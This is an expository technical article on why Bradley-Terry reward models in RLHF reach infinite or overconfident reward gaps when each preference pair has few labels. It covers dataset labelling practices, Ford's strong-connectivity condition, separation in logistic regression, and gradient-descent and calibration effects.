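# Why Bradley-Terry reward models degenerate on sparse preference labels, and whether reward-model ensembles fix it

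## Preference labels, reward scores and how the data are collected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. The formula converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. A typical dataset records only one choice for each pair, not a probability, and a reward model that fits those choices as closely as it can may drive its scores apart without limit. Remedies that researchers have tried include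 ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models.

### One prompt, from label to policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old asks for tips for his upcoming first date, which will be at the beach. One model's summary includes the girl, the beach and the question of what to bring. Another model's summary adds that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. The post is the prompt, the summaries are the responses, and together they form a preference pair. If a rater prefers the second summary, the dataset gains one label, stored as a prompt, a winner and a loser.

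The reward model starts as a language model. Its developers add an output layer that returns a single number, the reward score, for a prompt and a response. They then adjust the weights so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

The last step is to train the language model, usually called the policy. The policy generates a new summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy towards summaries with higher scores. No rater checks these scores during training, so the policy learns from any errors in them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in much the same way, using mostly instructions from its customers as prompts.

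### Scores and probabilities

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the logistic function σ is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 (odds of 2.7 to 1), and a gap of 5 gives about 0.993 (148 to 1). The curve flattens quickly, so doubling the gap from 5 to 10 adds less than one percentage point to the probability.

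To fit the scores, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss over the n labelled pairs, where y<sup>w</sup> is the recorded winner and y<sup>l</sup> the loser:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

Minimising this loss gives the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable, so it is a maximum-likelihood fit. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the winner scores 1 higher than the loser, 0.007 if it scores 5 higher, and slightly more than 5 if it scores 5 lower.

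It is less obvious what the probability refers to, since any one rater makes a definite choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Every response has a fixed underlying value, each rater perceives that value with their own bias, and the difference between a rater's biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. The Bradley-Terry probability is then the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers one response to the other. (A Gaussian distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model instead.) The randomness could equally come from the act of judging, since the same person might choose differently on another day. In either case, the probability describes many judgements, but the dataset usually contains only one for each pair of responses.

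The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every summary of the beach post changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The labels therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy. Developers set the level by convention. For the Reddit summaries, they shifted all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

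### From reward scores to a policy

Developers rarely train a policy on the reward score alone. They add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which training starts, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it has seen, and because an unpenalised policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

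KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It reweights each response in the reference policy by exp(reward/β). Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes Z(x) but not π*.

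Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term, β log Z(x), is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels from the gap. Substituting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss, with a trainable policy π in place of π*, gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

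$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\beta\log u_i^w - \beta\log u_i^l\big),$$

where u<sup>w</sup> is the winner's probability under π divided by its probability under the reference policy, and u<sup>l</sup> is the same ratio for the loser.

DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. Its implicit reward is β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), which matches an ordinary reward up to the per-prompt constant. With β at 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 means the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times what it is under the reference policy. DPO fits the same preference model to the same labels as reward-model training does, so anything the labels don't determine about the reward is also undetermined in DPO.

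### How many labels a pair gets

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect each pair to have one annotation, or at most a few, in many practical situations, and the early dataset papers support this. Developers have mostly preferred to have raters label new pairs rather than spend time relabelling old ones. For the Reddit summaries, they usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, with 10 to 20% of each rater's questions coming from a shared pool for calibration. OpenAI's contractors labelled most InstructGPT comparisons only once because of cost.

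*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's procedure, in which a single crowdworker chatted with a model and labelled its replies. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two possible replies and picked one, which yielded about four comparisons per conversation. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal wins. Two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, also take their labels from the person who wrote the prompt, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026).

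A single label can also summarize many people's votes. Stanford Human Preferences has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that a comment is labeled as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still earned a higher score. The training label records only which comment won and leaves out the size of the difference in score.

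Other developers collect several judgments per pair. The chip maker NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair for the datasets described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Raters scored each pair from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. NVIDIA then kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. It excluded pairs that averaged to zero from reward-model training. The standard Bradley-Terry loss still receives only one winner and one loser for each pair.

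MultiPref, another public dataset, has four annotations per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on it using one of the four annotations, picked at random, to imitate typical RLHF data. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says almost everyone reduces graded judgements to "chosen" and "rejected". He also points out that very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how it was collected, so the public datasets may not represent what the large laboratories use.

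### How many pairs a prompt gets

Many datasets have two responses per prompt, which gives one pair. OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Community Alignment users pick the best of four responses, so three pairs have a known winner, but the order of the other three responses is unknown. PRISM users score every response from 1 to 100, and any two scored responses make a pair.

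Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons but only one label for each pair, all from one person in one sitting. OpenAI found these comparisons so correlated that shuffling them together as if they were independent made its reward model overfit after a single pass.

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by votes on their answers. The Arena data they cite cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward dataset with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in just one. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models can work with fewer because they predict scores from the text of a response and can apply what they learn from one pair to another.

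### How often raters agree

Some papers report agreement as the percentage of cases in which two people choose the same response, where guessing would give 50%. Others report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappas in the table are weighted, so a large disagreement counts more than a small one.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels per pair | Agreement |
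|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | about 64,000 pairs in the largest scaling test | usually 1 | 72% between raters |
| InstructGPT | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 33,000 prompts | mostly 1 | 72.6% between training raters |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | about 162,000 pairs | 1 | about 63% between raters and researchers |
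| HelpSteer2-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 7,118 pairs after filtering | 3–5 | kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered |
| MultiPref | *ResponseRank* | 10,461 pairs, 5,323 prompts | 4 | kappa 0.268 (see below) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 40,476 pairs | 3–5 | kappa 0.890 filtered |

The high kappas, 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference and 0.890 for its successor, need careful interpretation because both were calculated after filtering. The HelpSteer2-Preference kappa was 0.489 before NVIDIA removed outlying scores and contested pairs. Most of the discarded pairs probably have a preference probability near one half.

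Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed the data with the disagreements restored. They counted a pair as diverging if raters picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that measure 39% of MultiPref pairs diverge, and MultiPref's kappa is the 0.268 in the table. For HelpSteer2, they derived preferences from each rater's separate scores for the two responses, and found that 24% of pairs diverge, with a kappa of 0.389. In the samples of diverging pairs they read, most disagreements had to do with length, format, taste or an ambiguous prompt, and careless rating explained little. A single label on such a pair depends a good deal on which rater gave it.

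Datasets from 2026 look similar where agreement has been checked. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs for testing reward models on legal questions, reports around 80% agreement from a blind second check of 5% of its pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which concerns video, has 64,390 pairs and reports a kappa of 0.68 on 1,000 of them.

People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the randomness in preference labels comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

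A rough calculation converts these percentages into reward gaps. If every pair had the same preference probability p, two independent raters would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72% then implies a p of about 0.83 and a reward gap of about 1.6. In real data, the preference is nearly certain for some pairs and close to even for others. But a single label looks the same in the dataset whether 19 raters in 20 would have given it or only 11 in 20.

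## When a table of scores has a finite best fit

The simplest reward model is a table with one free score for each response. It ignores the text of the responses, so only the labels constrain the scores. Ernst Zermelo published this model in 1929, more than two decades before Bradley and Terry, and statisticians have studied it since, mostly to rank chess players and sports teams. The theory gives an exact test for whether a table has a finite best fit, and typical preference data fail it.

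### One pair

Suppose k raters label a single pair and m of them prefer the first response. If g is the reward gap, the log-likelihood of their labels is

$$\ell(g) = m\log\sigma(g) + (k-m)\log\sigma(-g).$$

Its slope is m − kσ(g), which is zero when σ(g) = m/k. The best fit therefore makes the model's preference probability equal to the share of raters who chose the first response. Solving for the gap gives

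$$\hat g = \log\frac{m}{k-m}.$$

The slope falls steadily as g increases, so there is no other maximum. Two votes out of three give a gap of 0.69, and four out of five give 1.39.

If all k raters choose the first response, the slope becomes k(1 − σ(g)), which is positive for every g, so widening the gap always makes the labels more probable. The likelihood approaches 1 but never reaches it. The formula for the best gap divides by zero, and statisticians call the fitted gap infinite. A pair with only one label is always unanimous, so its fitted gap is infinite.

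Raters can easily be unanimous by chance. If each prefers the first response with probability p, independently of the others, all k agree with probability p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>:

| Labels on the pair | Unanimous if p = 0.55 | Unanimous if p = 0.73 | Unanimous if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 51% | 61% | 91% |
| 3 | 26% | 41% | 86% |
| 5 | 7% | 21% | 77% |
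| 10 | 0.3% | 4% | 60% |

If the true reward gap between two responses is 1, each label favours the better response with probability 0.73. With three labels, the fitted gap is infinite when they all agree, which happens 41% of the time. Otherwise it is 0.69 in one direction or the other, so it never equals the true gap. The infinite gap favours the wrong response for 27% of such pairs with one label each, and for about 5% of the unanimous pairs with three.

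In *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), Wang, Shah and Ravi point out that an estimate with any chance of being infinite has an infinite mean squared error. Its bias is undefined, because the average would have to combine plus infinity with minus infinity. Adding labels never removes the problem completely, since unanimity always has some probability. The problem rarely matters with hundreds of labels on a pair of similar responses, but with one label it is the normal case.

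### Many responses

When responses appear in more than one pair, a unanimous pair no longer guarantees an infinite gap. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, every pair is unanimous, but the best fit gives all three the same score. Raising A's score would make its win over B more probable and its loss to C less probable.

The labels form a graph in which each label is an arrow from winner to loser. In 1957 Lester Ford proved that a finite, unique fit exists if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that every response can reach every other by following the arrows. Equivalently, however one divides the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Ford's proof concerned positive "strengths", which are the exponentials of reward scores. Wu, Junker and Niezink extended it to the scores themselves in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying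 constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022). The fit is unique only once some convention fixes the overall level of the scores.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that no path of arrows leads from response a to response b. Put a and every response reachable from it into a lower group, and put the rest, including b, into an upper group. No arrow can lead from the lower group to the upper one, because the response it pointed to would then be reachable from a and belong to the lower group. Every label that compares responses from different groups is therefore a win for the upper group.

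Now add a positive number t to every score in the upper group. Gaps within each group stay the same, and each gap g<sub>i</sub> between an upper winner and a lower loser grows by t. The log-likelihood changes by

$$\Delta\ell = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labels between the groups}} \big[\log\sigma(g_i+t) - \log\sigma(g_i)\big].$$

If there is at least one such label, the change is positive, so every finite set of scores can be improved and there is no finite best fit. If there are no such labels, the change is zero, so any best fit has infinitely many equally good alternatives.

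The condition is also sufficient, because very wide gaps between scores lower the likelihood when the graph is strongly connected. If the scores of n responses span a range S, at least one gap between neighbouring scores must be S/(n − 1) or wider. By Ford's condition, some response below that gap has beaten one above it, and that win contributes less than −S/(n − 1) to the log-likelihood. No other label contributes more than zero, so the total falls towards minus infinity as S grows. The best scores must therefore lie within a finite range. They are unique up to adding the same constant to every score, because the log-likelihood curves downwards in every other direction.

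### A four-response example

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) includes the following example, with the objects relabelled A to D here. A beats B in two of three comparisons, and C beats D in two of three. A wins the only other comparison, which is against C.

Arrows run both ways between A and B and between C and D, but none leads from C or D back to A or B, so Ford's condition fails. The gap between A and B has a best value of log 2, or about 0.69, as does the gap between C and D. The gap between A and C has no finite best value.

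Adding a small fraction of a win to both sides of every compared pair makes the fit finite, but Yan's calculations show that the gap between A and C keeps growing as the fraction shrinks. The gap is 2.4 with a fraction of 0.1, 4.6 with 0.01, and 6.9 with 0.001. The gaps within the two groups settle at 0.69. The labels therefore determine only the direction of the gap between A and C, and its size depends on the fraction added.

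One upset win repairs the table. If C wins a rematch against A, they have one win each, and the fitted gap between them drops from infinity to zero. The upset does not have to involve A or C. Suppose D beats B instead. Arrows now lead from C to D, from D to B and from B to A, so every response can reach every other. The best scores, set to average zero, are:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.66 |
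| C | 0.09 |
| D | −0.09 |
| B | −0.66 |

The gap between A and C is now 0.56 (before rounding), although no rater has compared that pair again. The gap between A and B has grown from 0.69 to 1.31 because B's loss to D also counts against B.

The same problem occurs in sports leagues. In the 2008 National Football League season, each of the 32 teams played only 13 of the others. The Detroit Lions lost every game, and Yan notes that this was enough to make Ford's condition fail.

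### Three failures that are easy to confuse

A score table can lack a single answer for different reasons:

| Problem | When it occurs | Effect on the likelihood | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetermined constant | Always | None when all scores shift together | A convention, such as making the scores sum to zero |
| Unconnected groups | No label compares the two groups | None when one group's scores shift | Comparisons between the groups, with wins for both |
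| Infinite gap | All labels between two groups favour the same group | Rises as the winning group's scores rise | At least one win for the losing group |

The undetermined constant is harmless, but unconnected groups are a problem if someone needs to compare their members. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no number of labels within each group can rank a member of one group against a member of the other. A gap of zero, 5 or −100 between the groups would explain the labels equally well, so the labels don't push the fit to an extreme.

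The gap between two groups' scores becomes infinite when the groups have been compared and one group won every time. The labels rank the groups but set no upper limit on how far apart their scores can be.

The last two problems can occur together even when every response has some link to every other. If A beats both B and C, and B never meets C, the gaps from A to the other two are infinite. The gap between B and C could be anything. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2000), by Butler and Whelan, gives a procedure that sorts out such cases by checking which responses can reach which:

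- If arrows lead both ways between two responses, their fitted gap is finite.
- If arrows lead from the first to the second but not back, the fitted probability that the first wins is exactly 1.
- If arrows lead neither way, the fitted probability is arbitrary.

We can then drop the labels with a fitted probability of 1, and the remaining labels give finite scores within each strongly connected group. In the four-response example before the upset, this means dropping A's win over C and fitting the two groups separately.

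Butler and Whelan also warn against relying on the fitting program to reveal the problem. Most programs improve the scores step by step. If some best scores are infinite, the steps converge slowly or not at all, and the program eventually stops at its step limit and returns scores that look like any others.

Zermelo's own method, which is still in use, works with the strengths π<sub>i</sub>. It repeatedly applies the update

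$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{number of wins by } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)},$$

where n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of labels that compare i with j. In *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), Han, Lu and Xu restate the classical guarantee. If the arrows are strongly connected, the method reaches the best fit from any positive starting values. For a pair with a single label, the loser has no wins. Its strength becomes zero after one update, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity.

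Han and colleagues mainly study a faster family of updates that Mark Newman introduced, and find that some of them can fail to converge even when a finite fit exists. For example, if the first of two responses has won two of their three comparisons, the correct ratio of strengths is 2. The version of Newman's method that usually converges fastest sets the first strength to twice the second, and the second to half the first. If the strengths start equal and both are updated at once, their ratio alternates between 4 and 1 forever. Updating one strength at a time gives the correct ratio immediately. Failure to converge therefore doesn't prove that the best fit is infinite, and checking the arrows is more reliable.

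### How many comparisons are enough

Ford's condition can only be checked after the labels are collected. Someone planning a dataset will want to know how many comparisons make it likely to hold.

Each response needs more comparisons as the dataset grows. If 1,000 equally good responses are each compared ten times, a given response wins all ten comparisons with probability 1/1,024 and loses all ten with the same probability. On average, about two responses will be undefeated or winless, and even one is enough to violate the condition for a finite best fit. With 20 comparisons each, the expected number is about 0.002. The number of comparisons needed per response therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of responses. If some responses are much better than others, more comparisons are needed because upsets are rarer.

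When pairs are selected at random, there must also be enough of them to connect all the responses. Suppose each possible pair of n responses enters the dataset with probability q, so that each response is compared with about nq others. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) cites a standard result from graph theory that if q is below log n/n, there is a positive chance that the responses split into unconnected groups. For 1,000 responses, this threshold corresponds to comparing each response with about seven others.

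In 1999, Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao established when a finite fit becomes likely in tournaments where every pair meets equally often. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) traces later work on sparser designs. A 2020 theorem for randomly chosen pairs required about (log n)³ opponents per response. In 2022, Chen, Gao and Zhang reduced this to a constant multiple of log n, which matches the threshold for connection.

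Both of those results assume that every pair is equally likely to be chosen. In October 2026, Han and colleagues removed that assumption, allowing some pairs to be far more likely than others as long as n times the smallest probability grows faster than (log n)². If the true scores also stay within a bounded range, the probability of a finite, unique fit tends to one, and the largest error in any score gap tends to zero. For 1,000 responses, log n is 6.9, (log n)² is 48 and (log n)³ is 330. These numbers illustrate how the requirements scale, but they can't be used as thresholds because the theorems give growth rates without constants.

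Bong and Rinaldo's theorem applies to any pattern of comparisons. Its condition is on the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how firmly the comparisons connect the responses. The matrix weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the true preference probability. An evenly matched pair has a weight of 0.25, while a pair with a reward gap of 5 has a weight below 0.007 because an upset is so unlikely. With d responses and n labels, if this eigenvalue is at least 2 log d/n, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d. That bound is 20% for 100 responses and 2% for 10,000.

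All these theorems assume that the labels are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Preference datasets and leaderboards

In RLHF data, most responses appear in one pair, and most pairs have one label. In the graph, each such pair is a separate arrow joining the winner to the loser. The loser has no path back to the winner, so Ford's condition fails and the fitted gap is infinite. A score table can bring the loss on these pairs as close to zero as one likes by putting each winner far enough above its loser.

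Choosing better pairs could not give a dataset of this size a finite best fit. A finite best fit requires the arrows to be strongly connected, so every response must win and lose at least once. N responses therefore need at least N labels, and this kind of dataset has N/2.

Missing links between responses to different prompts do not matter. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the labels leave a constant undetermined in each prompt's scores. This constant does not affect the best policy, so it would be enough for Ford's condition to hold within each prompt. But if raters see a prompt's four responses as two separate pairs, the labels don't determine how the two winners rank against each other, and the policy still has to assign a probability to each.

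Collecting more pairs from the same rater may not help either. When an OpenAI contractor ranks nine responses, the higher-ranked response wins all 36 pairs, so every gap between scores in the best fit is infinite, just as with a single pair. When a Community Alignment user picks the best of four responses, the winner's score is infinitely far above the other three, and the gaps among those three are arbitrary.

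The best fit is finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Those chains exist only if raters disagree or contradict themselves on the right comparisons. For example, if two raters rank nine responses and agree only on which is best, that response never loses, so its fitted score is infinite.

Chatbot leaderboards have many more comparisons per pair, so Ford's condition is easy to meet for established models. The Chatbot Arena data has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. If they were spread evenly, each of the 8,385 possible pairs would have about 200 comparisons and each model about 26,000, so even a model that won 99% of the time would have about 260 losses. A newly added model with only a few votes could still be undefeated for a while.

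The difference comes mainly from what is being scored, rather than from the number of votes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaderboards apply the Bradley-Terry formula to language models, while reward models apply it to individual responses. On a leaderboard, every vote on a model's answers therefore adds to the evidence about that model's one score. If each Arena vote instead compared two newly generated responses, the same 1.7 million votes would give a response table 3.4 million scores to fit and 1.7 million separate arrows, each joining one pair, and the fitted gap within every pair would be infinite.

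A table of response scores also has no scores for responses outside it, but RLHF has to score new responses from the policy. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, compare scoring them to predicting how a new sports team will perform, which analysts can do from features such as its players or funding.

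## What changes when the scores come from a neural network

A neural network scores every response with the same weights, so a change that raises one summary's score also moves many others. A label on one Reddit post can therefore limit the reward gap on another, which never happens when a table stores a separate score for each response. As a result, some datasets have a finite best fit with a network but not with a table. But a large reward model can probably rank every training pair correctly, in which case its best-fitting gaps are infinite again.

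### Linear scores

The simplest model with shared weights describes each response by a list of features φ(x, y), such as its length, and adds them up with weights w. The score is r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). The reward gap on a labelled pair is w·d<sub>i</sub>, where d<sub>i</sub> is the winner's features minus the loser's, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-w\cdot d_i}\big).$$

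This is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to feature differences. A score table is the special case in which every response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others.

Albert and Anderson worked out in 1984 when logistic regression has a finite fit. Butler and Whelan apply their three cases to paired comparisons:

- **Complete separation:** some choice of weights gives every winner a higher score than its loser. The fitted probability of every recorded label is 1.
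- **Quasi-complete separation:** some choice of weights puts at least one winner ahead and no winner behind, but every such choice leaves at least one pair tied. Some fitted probabilities are 1 and the others are lower.
- **Overlap:** any weights that put one winner ahead put another winner behind. All fitted probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Yan's four-response example shows quasi-complete separation, because A always beats C, while in each of the other two pairs both responses win at least once. When the labels connect all the responses in a table, overlap is equivalent to Ford's condition.

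As with a table of scores, the fit diverges under either kind of separation. Adding a larger multiple of the separating weights raises the winner's score relative to the loser's in at least one comparison and lowers it in none, so the loss keeps falling.

Under overlap, large weights increase the loss. If we leave out directions that change no gap, there is a positive number c such that every weight vector of length 1 gives at least one pair a gap of −c or lower. Weights of length R then give at least one pair a gap of −cR or lower, and that pair alone adds at least cR/n to the loss. Beyond some length, the loss is higher than with all weights set to zero, so the best fit must be finite.

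### An example with two features

Suppose a summary's score depends on how many of the post's main points it covers and on its length in tens of words. Raters label one pair from each of three posts:

| What the winner has that the loser lacks | Difference in points | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|
| One more point | 1 | 0 |
| Ten more words | 0 | 1 |
| One more point and ten more words | 1 | 1 |

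Any two positive weights rank all three pairs correctly. The total loss is 0.75 if both weights are 1, 0.013 if both are 5, and 0.00009 if both are 10. It keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it.

On a fourth post, a rater prefers the summary that covers one point fewer and is ten words shorter, a feature difference of (−1, −1). Ranking the first two pairs correctly requires two positive weights, which rank this new pair wrongly. The four labels therefore overlap, and the best fit sets both weights to 0.42. The model now gives probability 0.60 to each of the first two labels, 0.70 to the third and 0.30 to the new one. If both weights were 5, the new label alone would add 10 to the total loss.

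A score table fitted to the same four labels would have four infinite gaps, because no two pairs share a response. The linear model has no infinite gaps, because the label on the fourth post limits the scores on the other three.

A surprising label doesn't always keep the fit from diverging. Suppose the fourth rater had preferred a summary with one more point and twenty fewer words. That label counts against length, but a weight of 3 on points and 1 on length still ranks all four pairs correctly, so the fit still diverges. A surprising label prevents divergence only if it rules out every set of weights that ranks the other pairs correctly, and a model with more features has more of these sets to rule out.

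### More parameters than pairs

If the n difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least n features, any set of labels is completely separable, even a random one. The equations w·d<sub>i</sub> = 1 then have a solution, which ranks every pair as labeled. Reversing a label only flips the sign of one vector, so the vectors stay independent and the equations still have a solution.

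Separation remains likely for somewhat larger datasets. By a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, if n difference vectors lie in general position in p dimensions, coin-toss labels are separable with probability

$$2^{1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This probability equals 1 up to n = p and exactly one half at n = 2p. For large p, it drops from near 1 to near 0 within a narrow range around 2p. The features can partly predict real labels, so real labels can stay separable in larger datasets than labels assigned by coin toss.

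Reward models have far more parameters than training pairs. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs, or about 20,000 to 160,000 parameters per pair. With that many parameters, some setting probably ranks every training pair correctly. The count doesn't prove this separation, because a network's parameters are not free weights on fixed features.

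If any setting of a reward model's weights scores every recorded winner above its loser, there is no finite best fit. The last layer is normally linear, so doubling its weights doubles every gap between the winner's and loser's scores. That lowers the loss, and each further doubling lowers it again.

No network can fit contradictory labels. A network gives identical text identical scores, so it cannot agree with both raters when they choose opposite responses from the same pair, or with all three labels when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A table can assign any scores to the responses in a dataset, so no network can separate labels that a table can't. But when each pair has one label and each response appears in only one pair, such contradictions arise only from duplicate responses.

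### What gradient descent does with separable labels

The loss pushes the gaps between scores toward infinity, but training stops after a limited number of steps, so every deployed reward model has finite scores. How large the gaps get depends on how long and how fast the model trains.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step downhill. Take one pair whose difference vector has length 1, start with a gap of zero, and let t be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For small steps the gap g grows at the rate

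$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \sigma(-g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}.$$

The growth rate is the probability that the model still gives to the opposite label. It shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero. Integrating gives g + e<sup>g</sup> = 1 + t, so after long training the gap is close to log t:

| Training time t | Reward gap | Probability given to the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.990 |
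| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |

Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the gap.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that many pairs together behave similarly. If a linear model can separate the labels, the weight vector's length grows roughly in proportion to log t under gradient descent, while its direction converges to the largest-margin solution. The margin of a direction is the smallest gap it produces on any training pair when the weight vector has length 1. In the two-feature example with the separable fourth label, the largest-margin direction gives points three times the weight of length. Only the two pairs with the smallest gaps determine that ratio.

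The error in the direction shrinks only about as fast as 1/log t, so the ranking of new responses can keep changing long after the training loss is close to zero. The theorem assumes fixed features, but a fine-tuned language model changes its features as it trains, so its gaps may not grow at exactly the rate in the theorem.

### Accurate rankings with overconfident probabilities

The direction of the weight vector determines which response scores higher, and its length determines how confident the model is. Multiplying every score by 5 leaves every ranking unchanged but raises a preference probability from 0.73 to 0.993.

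A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often new labels agree with it. Among the pairs where it gives one response a 90% chance of winning, that response should win about 90% of the time. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of held-out pairs as their labels do, and gives every pair a gap of the same size:

| Size of every gap | Stated probability | Accuracy | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
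| 1.1 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 75% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 75% | 1.26 |

The model is calibrated at a gap of 1.1. Once the gap passes about 2.4, its loss is higher than the 0.69 it would get by giving every pair a probability of one half. It still ranks three pairs in four correctly, so developers who check only accuracy would not notice the higher loss.

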